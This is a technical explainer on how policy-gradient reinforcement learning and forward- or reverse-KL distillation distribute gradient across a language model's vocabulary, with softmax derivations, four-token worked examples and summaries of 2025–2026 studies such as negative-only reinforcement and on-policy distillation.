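# Which tokens receive gradient: policy gradients on a model's own samples compared with distribution matching over the full vocabulary

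## What does it mean that a gradient reaches only the tokens a model generates?

Policy-gradient reinforcement learning and distillation both change how a language model behaves after its initial training on ordinary text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In distillation, a second model supplies a probability for every possible next word, and training moves the first model's probabilities towards those. Some versions of the two methods roughly fit the common argument that reinforcement learning can only work on text the model already writes, while distillation can push the model towards text it has never written. Other versions do not fit it.

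### Tokens, logits and shared weights

A language model works on tokens: words or fragments of words from a fixed list, the vocabulary. The list is long. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large models from the developer DeepSeek, puts it at more than 100,000 entries. The model takes in a prefix, meaning the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and returns one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. That score is the token's logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

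$$\pi_\theta(v \mid c) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_{v'} \exp(z_{v'})}$$

Here $c$ is the prefix, $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$ at that prefix, and $\theta$ denotes the model's weights. The program samples one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again. A rollout is a whole response sampled this way from the model being trained.

Suppose a model's vocabulary has four tokens and the prompt asks for the capital of Australia. The logits are 2 for Sydney, 1 for Melbourne, 0 for Perth and −4 for Canberra. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 66.4%, 24.4%, 9.0% and 0.16%, so the model samples the correct answer, Canberra, about once in 600 draws.

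Training cannot edit the −4 directly, because the model computes its logits from its weights, and the same weights produce the logits at every other prefix. In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) therefore split the gradient into two factors. The first is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits at a given prefix; for a single token, this is its direct gradient. The second is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how each logit at that prefix responds to each weight. The product of the two, summed over prefixes, determines the change in the weights. At given weights, the Jacobian is the same for every loss, so we can compare losses by comparing their direct gradients.

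How the model changes also depends on the Jacobian. An update on a question about Australia also shifts the logits on a question about Canada, so a token's logit can change without a direct gradient. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) qualifies its result on rare tokens by noting that, within a finite training budget, the direct signal for raising a token can shrink to nothing at one prefix while the model still learns the token through training at other prefixes.

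### The policy gradient and the support argument

The cleanest case of reinforcement learning on language models uses a verifier, a program that checks answers. *ReSyn* (2026), a project that generates reasoning problems together with their checkers, describes the loop. The training program picks a question, the model writes several candidate answers, the verifier gives each one a 1 or a 0, and a gradient step makes the correct ones more likely and the incorrect ones less. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the whole family of policy-gradient methods to one shape of update, which with the advantage as the score is

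$$\Delta\theta \propto A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)$$

The token $y_t$ is the one the model drew at position $t$, after the prefix $c_t$. The gradient term is the direction in weight space that makes this token more likely. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the token or the response scored than a baseline, such as the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. A positive advantage raises the token's log-probability and a negative one lowers it. Lambert explains that methods without a separate model for estimating values give every token in a response the same advantage, so training on a correct answer raises the log-probability of its useless tokens along with its useful ones.

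The support argument follows from this formula. The verifier scores only text that the model wrote, so a token the model did not draw never receives a reward. In the toy case, if the model writes eight answers, the chance that at least one of them is Canberra is about 1.3%. Otherwise all eight answers are wrong, every reward is 0, the average is also 0, and the update is zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review with the same title as Lambert's book, identifies this as the main difficulty of verifier training, where the rewards are fairly clean but successes may be rare and the space of responses is enormous.

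The argument takes its name from the support of a distribution, the set of tokens or responses with probability above zero. A softmax never returns exactly zero, so in theory the support is the entire vocabulary and the argument excludes nothing. (Strauss and colleagues use the same fact when they assume that a softmax teacher gives every possible response some probability.) In practice, the argument is about the empirical support, which is what a model produces at least once in a stated number of samples. Canberra is almost always outside the empirical support at eight samples and almost certainly inside it at ten thousand. "Never" in this debate therefore means "not within the sample budget", and whether the claim holds depends on the size of that budget.

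People have concluded from this argument that reinforcement learning can only rearrange what a model could already do and, more reassuringly, that training on a model's own text leaves the rest of its behaviour alone. Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026) report in *Disentangling Self-Distillation* that earlier work attributes reinforcement learning's milder forgetting to training on the model's own samples.

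Neither conclusion follows from the argument, which shows only that a token that isn't sampled never gets a score, not that its probability stays the same. The four probabilities must sum to one, so an update that lowers Sydney's probability must raise the probability of at least one other token, which could be Canberra. How much Canberra's probability rises depends on the softmax, not on the verifier.

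### Teachers, students and two divergences

Distillation replaces the verifier with a teacher, a model whose next-token distribution the student (the model being trained) has to match. The teacher is often larger than the student, but it need not be. *DeepSeek-V4* describes training more than ten specialist models and then merging them by using all of them as teachers for one student. Zuin and colleagues study self-distillation, where the teacher is a copy of the student with a reference answer in its prompt.

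To match two distributions, the training program needs a measure of how far apart they are. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short, and it has a direction. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_v \pi_T(v \mid c)\, \log \frac{\pi_T(v \mid c)}{\pi_\theta(v \mid c)}$$

Reverse KL weights each token by the student's:

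$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid c)\, \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid c)}{\pi_T(v \mid c)}$$

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise, so they share a target, but they weight the tokens differently. Suppose the teacher gives Canberra 97% and each of the other three cities 1%. With natural logarithms, the forward KL is about 6.1, and Canberra's term accounts for all of it (the other three are slightly negative). The reverse KL is about 3.8, but Canberra's term contributes only −0.01. Almost all of the total comes from the probability that the student puts on the three wrong cities. The gradients are just as lopsided as these shares of the loss. Zuin and colleagues write that forward KL pushes up the tokens the teacher favours "whether or not the student already gives them mass". Under reverse KL, the student's own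 probabilities scale the correction.

### Who writes, how many tokens, whose weights

On-policy distillation trains a student to match a teacher at prefixes the student wrote. The term specifies where the prefixes come from but leaves two other design choices open.

If the teacher or a fixed dataset supplies the prefix, the student trains on text that it might never produce in use. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives the example of a student that makes a mistake halfway through a mathematical solution. The teacher's original solution doesn't show how to continue from that mistake, whereas a teacher that scores the student's own prefix can still give guidance there. That guidance may be poor, because the teacher now has to continue from a mistake that it might not have made. Strictly, only text from the current student counts as on-policy,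 and rollouts from an older version of the weights are already slightly stale.

Losses differ in how many tokens they use at each prefix. A sampled-token loss uses only the probability of the token drawn, while a full-vocabulary loss sums over every token. A top-k loss uses only the k highest-ranked tokens; *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses the 16 tokens that the student considers most probable. Even a loss that uses one token's probability can send gradient to the logits of other tokens, because the softmax makes that probability depend on every logit at the prefix. Song and Zheng therefore distinguish the teacher scores that enter the loss from the student logits that receive gradient.

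The remaining choice is whether to weight tokens by the student's probabilities or the teacher's. A full-vocabulary loss multiplies each token's term by the chosen probability, while a sampled-token loss weights tokens through sampling, because a token that the student generates twice as often enters the loss twice as often.

Here is where the common methods fall. Supervised fine-tuning, in the second row, trains a model to predict a given response token by token.

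| Method | Who writes the prefix | Tokens the loss reads at each position | Whose probabilities weight them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | Student | One: the token the student drew | Student's, through the draw |
| Supervised fine-tuning on teacher text | Teacher | One: the token the teacher drew | Teacher's, through the draw |
| Sampled-token on-policy distillation | Student | One: the token the student drew | Student's, through the draw |
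| Full-vocabulary reverse KL on student prefixes | Student | All | Student's, in the sum |
| Forward KL on student prefixes | Student | All, or the top k | Teacher's, in the sum |

Reinforcement learning with a verifier and sampled-token on-policy distillation both score only the tokens the model generates. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a company research post that helped popularise the sampled-token method, implements it by taking reinforcement learning code and swapping the reward, so that each sampled token's advantage is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. The post calls the reinforcement learning signal sparse and the distillation signal dense. This is a real difference, because a verifier gives one score for a whole response, while a teacher gives one for each token in it.

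Supervised fine-tuning also computes its loss from one token per position, but it can directly raise the probability of a token the student has never generated, because the teacher chooses the token. If the teacher writes "Canberra", the loss is computed on "Canberra", however low the student's probability for it. Reinforcement learning is therefore limited to the student's own tokens because the student does the sampling, not because the loss uses one token per position.

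*SWE-OPD* (2026), a study of distillation for coding agents, shows that at a fixed prefix the sampled-token loss has, on average over draws, the same gradient as full-vocabulary reverse KL. The sampled-token loss includes Canberra on average once in 600 visits, at full weight, while the full-vocabulary loss includes it on every visit at a six-hundredth of the weight. Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, calls sampled-token feedback "blind to alternatives". This is true of any single draw, but many draws cover the alternatives in proportion to the student's probabilities. Consistent with this, *DeepSeek-V4* says it uses the full vocabulary because the one-token estimate gives noisy gradients and often unstable training, and summing over all tokens steadies the gradients.

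The direction of the KL and the source of the prefixes are usually chosen together for a mathematical reason, which Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*. The forward KL between complete responses breaks up into token-level forward KL at teacher-written prefixes, and the reverse KL breaks up into token-level reverse KL at student-written prefixes, which is why these are the two standard recipes. At the level of single tokens, though, either divergence can be used at either kind of prefix. Forward KL at student-written prefixes, one of the less usual combinations, resembles DAgger, an older imitation learning method in which the learner acts and an expert labels the situations it gets into. *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses this combination for models that transcribe text from images. According to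 the paper, it adds candidates that the teacher supports but that appear nowhere in the student's response.

"On-policy against distribution matching" is a poor way to frame the question because the two labels aren't opposites. "On-policy" describes who wrote the prefix, while "distribution matching" suggests that the loss covers many tokens but leaves their weighting unspecified. Full-vocabulary reverse KL on student prefixes is both. An experiment that compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on teacher text changes the author of the prefix, the weighting, and the source of the score together, so a difference in what the models learn or forget can't be attributed to any one of them. Thinking Machines remarks that fine-tuning "adds support for new tokens" while reverse-KL methods work within the support the student starts with. This remark is about the weighting, not about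 on-policy training, since a student that trains with forward KL on its own prefixes is on-policy and can still add support for new tokens.

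## Which logits does a policy gradient on sampled tokens move?

A policy gradient on a single sampled token moves the logit of every token in the vocabulary, so reinforcement learning doesn't only change the tokens the model writes. The logit of each unsampled token moves by an amount that depends on that token's current probability, regardless of whether it would have been a good choice.

### One sampled token

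The policy-gradient update contains the log-probability of $y$, the token the model drew. Taking the logarithm of the softmax splits it into two parts:

$$\log \pi(y \mid c) = z_y - \log \sum_{u} \exp(z_u)$$

Now differentiate with respect to the logit $z_v$ of any token $v$. The part $z_y$ contributes 1 if $v$ is the drawn token and 0 if it isn't, which we can write as $\mathbf{1}[v=y]$. The logarithm of the sum contributes $\exp(z_v) / \sum_u \exp(z_u)$, and that is just the softmax formula for the probability of $v$. Subtracting gives

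$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(y \mid c)}{\partial z_v} = \mathbf{1}[v = y] - \pi(v \mid c)$$

*A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives it the same way. The $\pi(v \mid c)$ term comes entirely from the sum in the softmax's denominator, which includes every token, whether or not it was sampled.

The training step multiplies this gradient by the advantage $A$. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, write out the resulting change for GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used method that compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt:

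$$\Delta z_v = \eta A \left(\mathbf{1}[v = y] - \pi(v \mid c)\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The formula treats the logits as directly trainable parameters, so it omits changes that come through shared weights. It also omits clipping, which stops the gradient on a token once its probability has moved too far from its value when the model generated the rollout.

A version of the capital-city example with rounder numbers has four tokens, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.70, 0.25, 0.049 and 0.001. The table shows what happens after three different draws, using a step size of 1, which is far larger than a real step but makes the effects visible.

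| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 70% | 25% | 4.9% | 0.100% |
| **A drawn, advantage +1:** logit change | +0.30 | −0.25 | −0.049 | −0.001 |
| Probability after | 79.6% | 16.4% | 3.9% | 0.084% |
| **A drawn, advantage −1:** logit change | −0.30 | +0.25 | +0.049 | +0.001 |
| Probability after | 58.1% | 36.0% | 5.8% | 0.112% |
| **B drawn, advantage −1:** logit change | +0.70 | −0.75 | +0.049 | +0.001 |
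| Probability after | 89.2% | 7.5% | 3.3% | 0.063% |

When A earns a reward, D's logit falls by only 0.001, yet D loses 16% of its probability. Almost all of that loss comes from the rise in A's logit, which increases the softmax denominator. A token's probability can therefore change substantially even when the gradient on its logit is tiny.

When A is penalised instead, the signs flip and A loses about 12 percentage points. B gains 93% of what A lost and D about 0.1%. The verifier has not checked B or D. If D is the right answer and B is another wrong one, this update has mostly moved probability from one wrong answer to another. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, derive the same logit gradient and warn that penalising one token can raise the probability of other wrong ones.

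In the bottom case in the table, penalising B raises D's logit slightly, but D's probability drops by more than a third because A's logit rises by 0.70 and A gains all the probability that the other tokens lose. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls this the squeeze effect: when the penalised token isn't the most probable one, the most probable one gets the largest boost. Luo and colleagues derive a general rule for entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. Penalising a token above a certain probability spreads the distribution out, and penalising one below it sharpens the distribution. The threshold depends on the distribution, and here only A is above it. Penalising wrong answers therefore doesn't always make unlikely tokens more probable.

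A rare token gets a large update when the model draws it, but the model seldom does. If the model draws D and it earns an advantage of +1, D's logit rises by 0.999 and A's falls by 0.70. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) measures the size of an update by the length of the gradient vector, which for a drawn token $y$ is the square root of $(1-\pi(y))^2$ plus the squared probabilities of all the other tokens. This length is 1.25 when the model draws D and 0.39 when it draws A.

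### The average over draws

To see where training goes over many draws, we need the average of these updates. Let $Q(v)$ be the expected reward of a response once the model has chosen token $v$ at this prefix and continues writing in its usual way. Let $V$ be the average of $Q$ over the tokens the model might choose:

$$V = \sum_{v} \pi(v)\, Q(v)$$

The model draws token $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$, and the draw then earns $Q(y)$ on average. The expected gradient on the logit of $v$ is therefore

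$$\sum_{y} \pi(y)\, Q(y) \left(\mathbf{1}[v=y] - \pi(v)\right)$$

Only $y = v$ survives in the part with the indicator, leaving $\pi(v)Q(v)$. In the other part, $\pi(v)$ comes out of the sum, and what remains inside is $V$. So

$$\text{expected gradient on } z_v = \pi(v)\left(Q(v) - V\right)$$

On average, a token's logit rises if the token leads to better results than the model's typical choice at that point, and falls if it leads to worse ones. The factor $\pi(v)$ makes these changes smaller for tokens the model seldom picks.

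Subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't change the average update. The average of $\mathbf{1}[v=y]$ over draws is $\pi(v)$, so the bracket averages to zero, and so does any constant times the bracket. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) gives the general condition that the baseline may depend on the prefix but not on the token chosen. Baselines are used to reduce noise, but they also change individual updates. A wrong answer with reward 0 moves no logits unless a positive baseline gives it a negative advantage, in which case it moves every logit.

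The model only reaches a given prefix some of the time, so averaging over whole responses multiplies the expression by the probability of the prefix. Strauss and colleagues find the same three-part product in on-policy distillation over whole responses: the probability of the prefix, the student's probability of the token, and a score with its average subtracted. The factor $\pi(v)$ therefore appears because the student does the sampling, not because of the verifier.

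The formula shows that sampling a token more often doesn't by itself widen its lead on average. Suppose all four tokens are equally good and every draw earns +1. A's logit gains 0.30 on the 70% of draws that pick A and loses 0.70 on the other 30%, which cancels exactly. For A to pull ahead on average, it has to earn more than $V$. Otherwise its lead can grow only through the luck of particular draws and through details of the algorithm that the average leaves out. A common explanation of why reinforcement learning makes models repetitive, which Peng and colleagues give, is that the model samples its most likely token most often, so positive advantages reinforce that token most often and widen its lead. They did see that token take over during training, but how often the model samples it doesn't explain this alone.

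### What happens if only D is correct

Suppose D earns a reward of 1 and the other three tokens earn 0. Then $V$ is 0.001, and the expected gradient on D's logit is 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.001. This has the right sign, but it averages over very unequal draws. With no baseline, on average 999 draws in a thousand give no gradient, and the remaining one gives D's logit a gradient of 0.999.

The chance that $K$ independent samples all miss a token of probability $p$ is $(1-p)^K$. For D and 16 samples, this is $0.999^{16}$, or 98.4%. The model needs 693 samples for an even chance of drawing D at least once and about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Peng and colleagues sum $1-(1-p)^K$ over the vocabulary to count how many different tokens appear at a given point in a batch of rollouts. In this example, 16 samples contain 2.6 of the four tokens on average. A and B almost always appear, C appears slightly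 more often than not, and D hardly ever appears.

As in the capital-city example, a group of answers that are all wrong produces no update. But if one of the 16 answers happens to be D, GRPO reinforces it very strongly. GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group's average by the group's standard deviation, which gives that answer an advantage of nearly 4.

Researchers choose problems and models to avoid cases where every sampled answer is wrong. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, sampled 16 answers to each candidate training problem and kept only the problems where the model got between 1 and 15 right. For a set of graph puzzles, they left out their smaller models because those models solved none in 16 attempts, so reinforcement learning would have had no correct answers to reinforce.

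The "own samples" argument is right that a token gets no evaluation of its own until the model samples it, and that its expected direct gradient shrinks in proportion to its probability. But this does not imply that an unsampled token's logit stays fixed, or that training permanently excludes a rare token.

Theorems about permanent exclusion exist for a simpler problem called a bandit, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of a fixed set of actions and collects a reward. A single prefix with four freely adjustable logits is a bandit. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that the sampled softmax update converges to the best action with probability one, and *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the result to any fixed learning rate. The later proof depends on showing that the learner tries the best action infinitely often, however unlikely that action was at the start.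 This rules out permanent exclusion in the bandit, but only given unlimited steps. Luo and colleagues present a few thousand stable training steps as an achievement, so for a token like D, it matters much more whether learning can happen within the run than whether it is possible in principle.

The sampling program can also exclude a token entirely. Large training systems often generate rollouts with separate software, whose probabilities can differ from those of the model being trained. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives the usual correction, which reweights each response by the ratio of the two probabilities. The correction is valid only if the sampling program gives a nonzero probability to everything the trained model could write. Top-p sampling breaks this condition because it keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a set total probability, and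 discards the rest. With a total of 95%, the program could choose only A or B, so D would never be sampled.

### Training only on wrong answers

If a policy gradient also moves the logits of tokens that weren't sampled, a model should be able to improve without ever getting a reward for a correct answer. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia et al., 2025) tested this by training one copy of a model only on its correct answers, with a reward of +1, and another only on its incorrect answers, with a reward of −1. It compared both with GRPO and other standard methods.

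Zhu and colleagues differentiate the probability of the drawn token when they should differentiate its logarithm, so their formulas multiply every logit gradient by an extra $\pi(y)$. For a draw of A this makes little difference, shrinking the changes to 70% of the values in the table. For a draw of D it makes the update a thousand times too small, 0.001 instead of 0.999. The extra factor also counts the probability twice, since sampling already makes draws of D rare. Their conclusion about direction still holds, because the factor is the same for every token in a given update, so a penalty raises the other logits in proportion to their probabilities. But their formulas wrongly imply that a penalty on a rare token barely changes the logits.

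This problem doesn't affect the experiments, because the loss Zhu and colleagues actually trained with divides the sampled token's probability by its value at sampling time. When the two are equal, as they are at the start of each batch, the derivative of that ratio equals the derivative of the log-probability.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with eight rollouts per problem. They sampled 256 answers to each test problem and computed Pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among $k$. AIME 2025 and AMC23 are sets of competition problems. All figures are percentages.

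| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 | AMC23, Pass@1 | AMC23, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |

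With penalties alone, the model gained 12.5 points on MATH at a single attempt, nearly as much as with GRPO, and lost nothing at 256 attempts. Training on correct answers alone brought a similar gain at one attempt but cost 5.7 points at 256. (The AIME figures at 256 attempts are weaker evidence. The set has 30 problems, so the lead of the wrong-answers-only model over the base model is two problems.)

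Zhu and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, with its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length, turned off. Penalties alone brought its single-attempt accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, almost the 94.5% it scores with thinking on, while training on correct answers alone didn't improve it. They interpret this as penalties moving probability towards alternatives that were already plausible under the model, which refines its existing knowledge and adds little that is new. This is consistent with the softmax gradient, which moves most of the probability that A loses to B, so penalties help when B is a good answer.

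These results are puzzling because training only on correct answers and training only on wrong answers have the same expected gradient. The first maximises the probability of a correct answer, and the second minimises the probability of a wrong one. These probabilities add up to one, so the two objectives differ only by a constant. In the example where only D is correct, both raise D's logit by 0.000999 per draw on average. Rewarding correct answers raises it by 0.999 on about one draw in a thousand, while penalising wrong answers raises it by 0.001 on each of the other 999.

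The gap between the two models must therefore come from something the expected gradient leaves out, and there are several possible sources. Zhu and colleagues make several updates from each batch of rollouts, so the ratio drifts away from one and clipping takes effect. They also average over the tokens in each response, which gives long and short answers different weights. The noise differs too, because one method takes a step for every correct answer and the other for every wrong one. When three quarters of the answers are correct, training on correct answers takes three times as many steps to produce the same average movement. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can improve without any reward for correct answers, but weaker evidence that penalties are inherently better at preserving variety.

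Zhu and colleagues report that performance declines if training on wrong answers continues for hundreds of steps, and they tested only Qwen models. Peng and colleagues later repeated the comparison on Llama3.2-3B-Instruct. Penalties alone raised its average single-attempt score on six mathematics benchmarks from 14.2% to 22.5%, compared with 23.3% for GRPO, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen.

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) reports worse results on some other models. A model already distilled from a stronger reasoner deteriorated when trained on only correct or only wrong answers. Qwen3-8B-Base did not improve steadily when trained on wrong answers alone, and it ended up writing garbled characters. Tang and colleagues attribute this to penalties that keep shifting probability from likely tokens to irrelevant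 ones.

Zhu and colleagues proposed a compromise that keeps the penalties for wrong answers at full strength and cuts the weight of correct answers to a tenth. It failed most clearly when Peng and colleagues tried it on logic puzzles that the model could hardly solve before training. Qwen2.5-7B solved 3.1% of the puzzles in one attempt before training, 34.0% after training with GRPO, and 0.8% after training with the compromise. With 128 attempts per puzzle, the untrained model solved 28.7%, and the model trained with the compromise solved 3.9%.

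The four-token example suggests why. If only D is correct and every wrong answer gets a reward of −1, then A's logit falls by 0.30 when the model draws A and rises by 0.70 when it draws B or C. These changes almost cancel, averaging −0.0007 per draw. Nearly all of the movement is noise, because penalties can't separate good tokens from bad ones when almost every token the model draws is wrong.

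## How do forward and reverse KL spread gradient over the vocabulary?

Unlike a verifier, a teacher assigns token D a probability at every prefix, whether or not the student samples D. How much that probability changes D's logit depends on the divergence. With forward KL, the gradient on each token's logit is the difference between the two models' probabilities for that token. Reverse KL scales each token's gradient by the student's probability for it, even when the loss sums over the whole vocabulary.

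This example uses the four-token student from the last section and a teacher that gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.50. The teacher's most likely token, D, is the one the student almost never generates. At a fixed prefix, $s(v)$ is the student's probability of token $v$ and $t(v)$ is the teacher's.

### The two gradients

Forward KL splits into a part that depends only on the teacher and a part that depends on the student:

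$$\mathrm{KL}(t \,\|\, s) = \sum_u t(u) \log t(u) - \sum_u t(u) \log s(u)$$

Training leaves the teacher alone, so the first sum is a constant. For the second, we can reuse the derivative of $\log s(u)$ with respect to the logit $z_v$, which is $\mathbf{1}[u=v] - s(v)$:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}(t \,\|\, s)}{\partial z_v} = -\sum_u t(u)\left(\mathbf{1}[u=v] - s(v)\right) = s(v) - t(v)$$

Reverse KL takes one more step, because the student's probabilities appear both as the weights and inside the logarithm. The product rule gives two sums:

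$$\sum_u \frac{\partial s(u)}{\partial z_v} \log \frac{s(u)}{t(u)} + \sum_u s(u)\, \frac{\partial \log s(u)}{\partial z_v}$$

The second sum is the derivative of $\sum_u s(u)$. That total always equals one, so its derivative is zero. In the first sum, the derivative of $s(u)$ is $s(u)(\mathbf{1}[u=v] - s(v))$, which leaves

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}(s \,\|\, t)}{\partial z_v} = s(v)\left[\log \frac{s(v)}{t(v)} - \mathrm{KL}(s \,\|\, t)\right]$$

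Training moves each logit against its gradient. The table shows one step of size 1 from the same starting point under each divergence.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probability before | 70% | 25% | 4.9% | 0.100% |
| Teacher's probability | 30% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| **Forward KL:** logit change | −0.400 | −0.150 | +0.051 | +0.499 |
| Student's probability after | 63.6% | 29.2% | 7.0% | 0.223% |
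| **Reverse KL:** logit change | −0.046 | −0.034 | +0.073 | +0.007 |
| Student's probability after | 69.3% | 25.1% | 5.5% | 0.104% |

D's logit rises about 71 times as far under forward KL as under reverse KL. Reverse KL pushes C the most, even though the teacher gives D five times the probability of C. The bracket in the reverse-KL formula is larger in magnitude for D (−7.0) than for C (−1.5), but the student gives C 49 times the probability of D, which outweighs this difference.

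A forward KL step can move a token's probability away from the teacher's. B's probability rises from 25% to 29%, further from the teacher's 10%, even though its logit falls, because A's logit falls by more. D is still at only 0.22% after this step, which is far larger than any real one, so we can't tell from the size of one step how long the model takes to learn D. The next section works this out.

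Reverse KL's gradient has no upper limit on tokens that are likely under the student but very unlikely under the teacher, as Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) point out in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*. Suppose the teacher gives B a probability of one in a million and the rest of B's probability goes to A. One step of reverse KL then lowers B's logit by 2.24, while forward KL lowers it by 0.25. If the teacher's probability for B falls to one in a trillion, the reverse-KL step grows to 4.8 and the forward-KL step stays at 0.25. Forward KL can never move a logit by more than 1 at this step size, because its gradient is the difference between two probabilities.

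So reverse KL acts strongly on tokens to which the student gives far too much probability, and weakly on tokens the teacher favors but the student almost never produces. This difference from forward KL exists even when the student can match the teacher exactly. The usual labels, "mode-covering" for forward KL and "mode-seeking" for reverse KL, describe where training ends up when the student can't.

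### Full-vocabulary reverse KL is a policy gradient

In the last section, the expected policy gradient on a token's logit came out as the student's probability of the token times $Q(v) - V$, where $Q(v)$ is the token's expected reward and $V$ is the average of $Q$ over the student's draws. Now let the reward be the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, so that $Q(v) = \log(t(v)/s(v))$. The average becomes

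$$V = \sum_v s(v) \log \frac{t(v)}{s(v)} = -\mathrm{KL}(s \,\|\, t)$$

and the expected policy gradient is

$$s(v)\left[\log \frac{t(v)}{s(v)} + \mathrm{KL}(s \,\|\, t)\right]$$

This is the reverse-KL gradient with its sign flipped. The two updates are identical because the policy gradient method maximizes reward, while reverse-KL training minimizes a loss. The proof assumes that the prefix and the teacher are fixed, the token is sampled from the current student, and the reward is treated as a constant when computing the gradient.

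Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient*, prove the same result for the gradient on the model's weights.

In the example, the full-vocabulary loss raises D's logit by 0.007 on every visit to this prefix. The sampled-token method, with the raw log ratio as the advantage, produces the same average update but with much more noise. When the student draws A, the advantage is −0.85 and D's logit rises by 0.0008. When it draws D, the advantage is +6.2 and D's logit rises by 6.2. Over 1,000 draws, D's logit rises by about 7.0 on average, but 6.2 of that comes from a single draw that may not happen. The standard deviation of D's update is 28 times its mean, so it takes nearly 800 draws at this prefix for the standard error of the average update to shrink to the size of the mean.

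Summing over the whole vocabulary therefore removes the noise from sampling tokens but keeps the student's weighting. Noise from sampling prefixes remains, since the student still writes those. Switching from the sampled-token loss to full-vocabulary reverse KL to teach D makes the gradient on D steadier but doesn't change its average size.

For a token $y$ that the student draws, $\log(s(y)/t(y))$ is an unbiased estimate of the reverse KL, but differentiating it directly as a loss gives the wrong gradient. The teacher's term has no gradient, and the student's term contributes $\mathbf{1}[v=y] - s(v)$, which averages to zero over the student's draws. Changing the student also changes which tokens it draws, and differentiating the estimate for one drawn token misses this effect. Using the log ratio as an advantage avoids the problem. Liu and colleagues warn about the same kind of bias in the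 KL penalties that reinforcement learning programs often add to keep a model near its starting point.

The equivalence also holds only for a given prefix. Choosing D affects which prefixes come later, and ordinary reinforcement learning would credit D with the rewards of later tokens. Most on-policy distillation omits this credit. Liu and colleagues leave it out because they judge it negligible beside the verifier's reward and think the noise from estimating it would outweigh the benefit.

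If training does include the later rewards, it minimises the reverse KL between complete responses. Strauss and colleagues show that this has the same gradient as token-level reverse KL towards an altered teacher:

$$\bar t(v) \propto t(v)\, \exp(-R(v))$$

Here $R(v)$ is the reverse KL between the student's and the teacher's distributions over everything that might follow $v$. If the two agree after A, B and C but have a divergence of 3 after D, D's share in the altered teacher drops from 50% to 4.7%. A student that hasn't been trained on continuations of D will probably continue badly from it, so counting future divergence makes D even harder to learn at first. Strauss and colleagues call this the future agreement bias. It fades as the student learns to continue from D, but the student must generate D to get that training.

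### Forward KL from a single token

Forward KL gives each token's logit a gradient proportional to the difference between the student's and teacher's probabilities for that token. A token to which both give a probability of one in a million gets no gradient, and no token's gradient can exceed the larger of its two probabilities. In the example, A and D account for 82% of the total movement. In a real vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the student and teacher give nearly all tokens similarly low probabilities, so forward KL barely changes their logits.

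Nor does forward KL need to see the whole vocabulary. Suppose the teacher draws one token $y$ at the prefix and the student trains on it with cross-entropy, the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning, which is $-\log s(y)$. The gradient on $z_v$ is $s(v) - \mathbf{1}[v=y]$. The teacher draws $v$ with probability $t(v)$, so the average gradient is

$$s(v) - t(v)$$

which is the forward-KL gradient. In the example, the teacher draws D half the time. D's logit then rises by 0.999, and it falls by 0.001 when the teacher draws anything else, for an average of +0.499. A single draw has a standard deviation about equal to its mean, compared with 28 times the mean for the student's draws under reverse KL. The trap of the previous section doesn't arise here either, because the teacher makes the draw and changing the student doesn't affect it.

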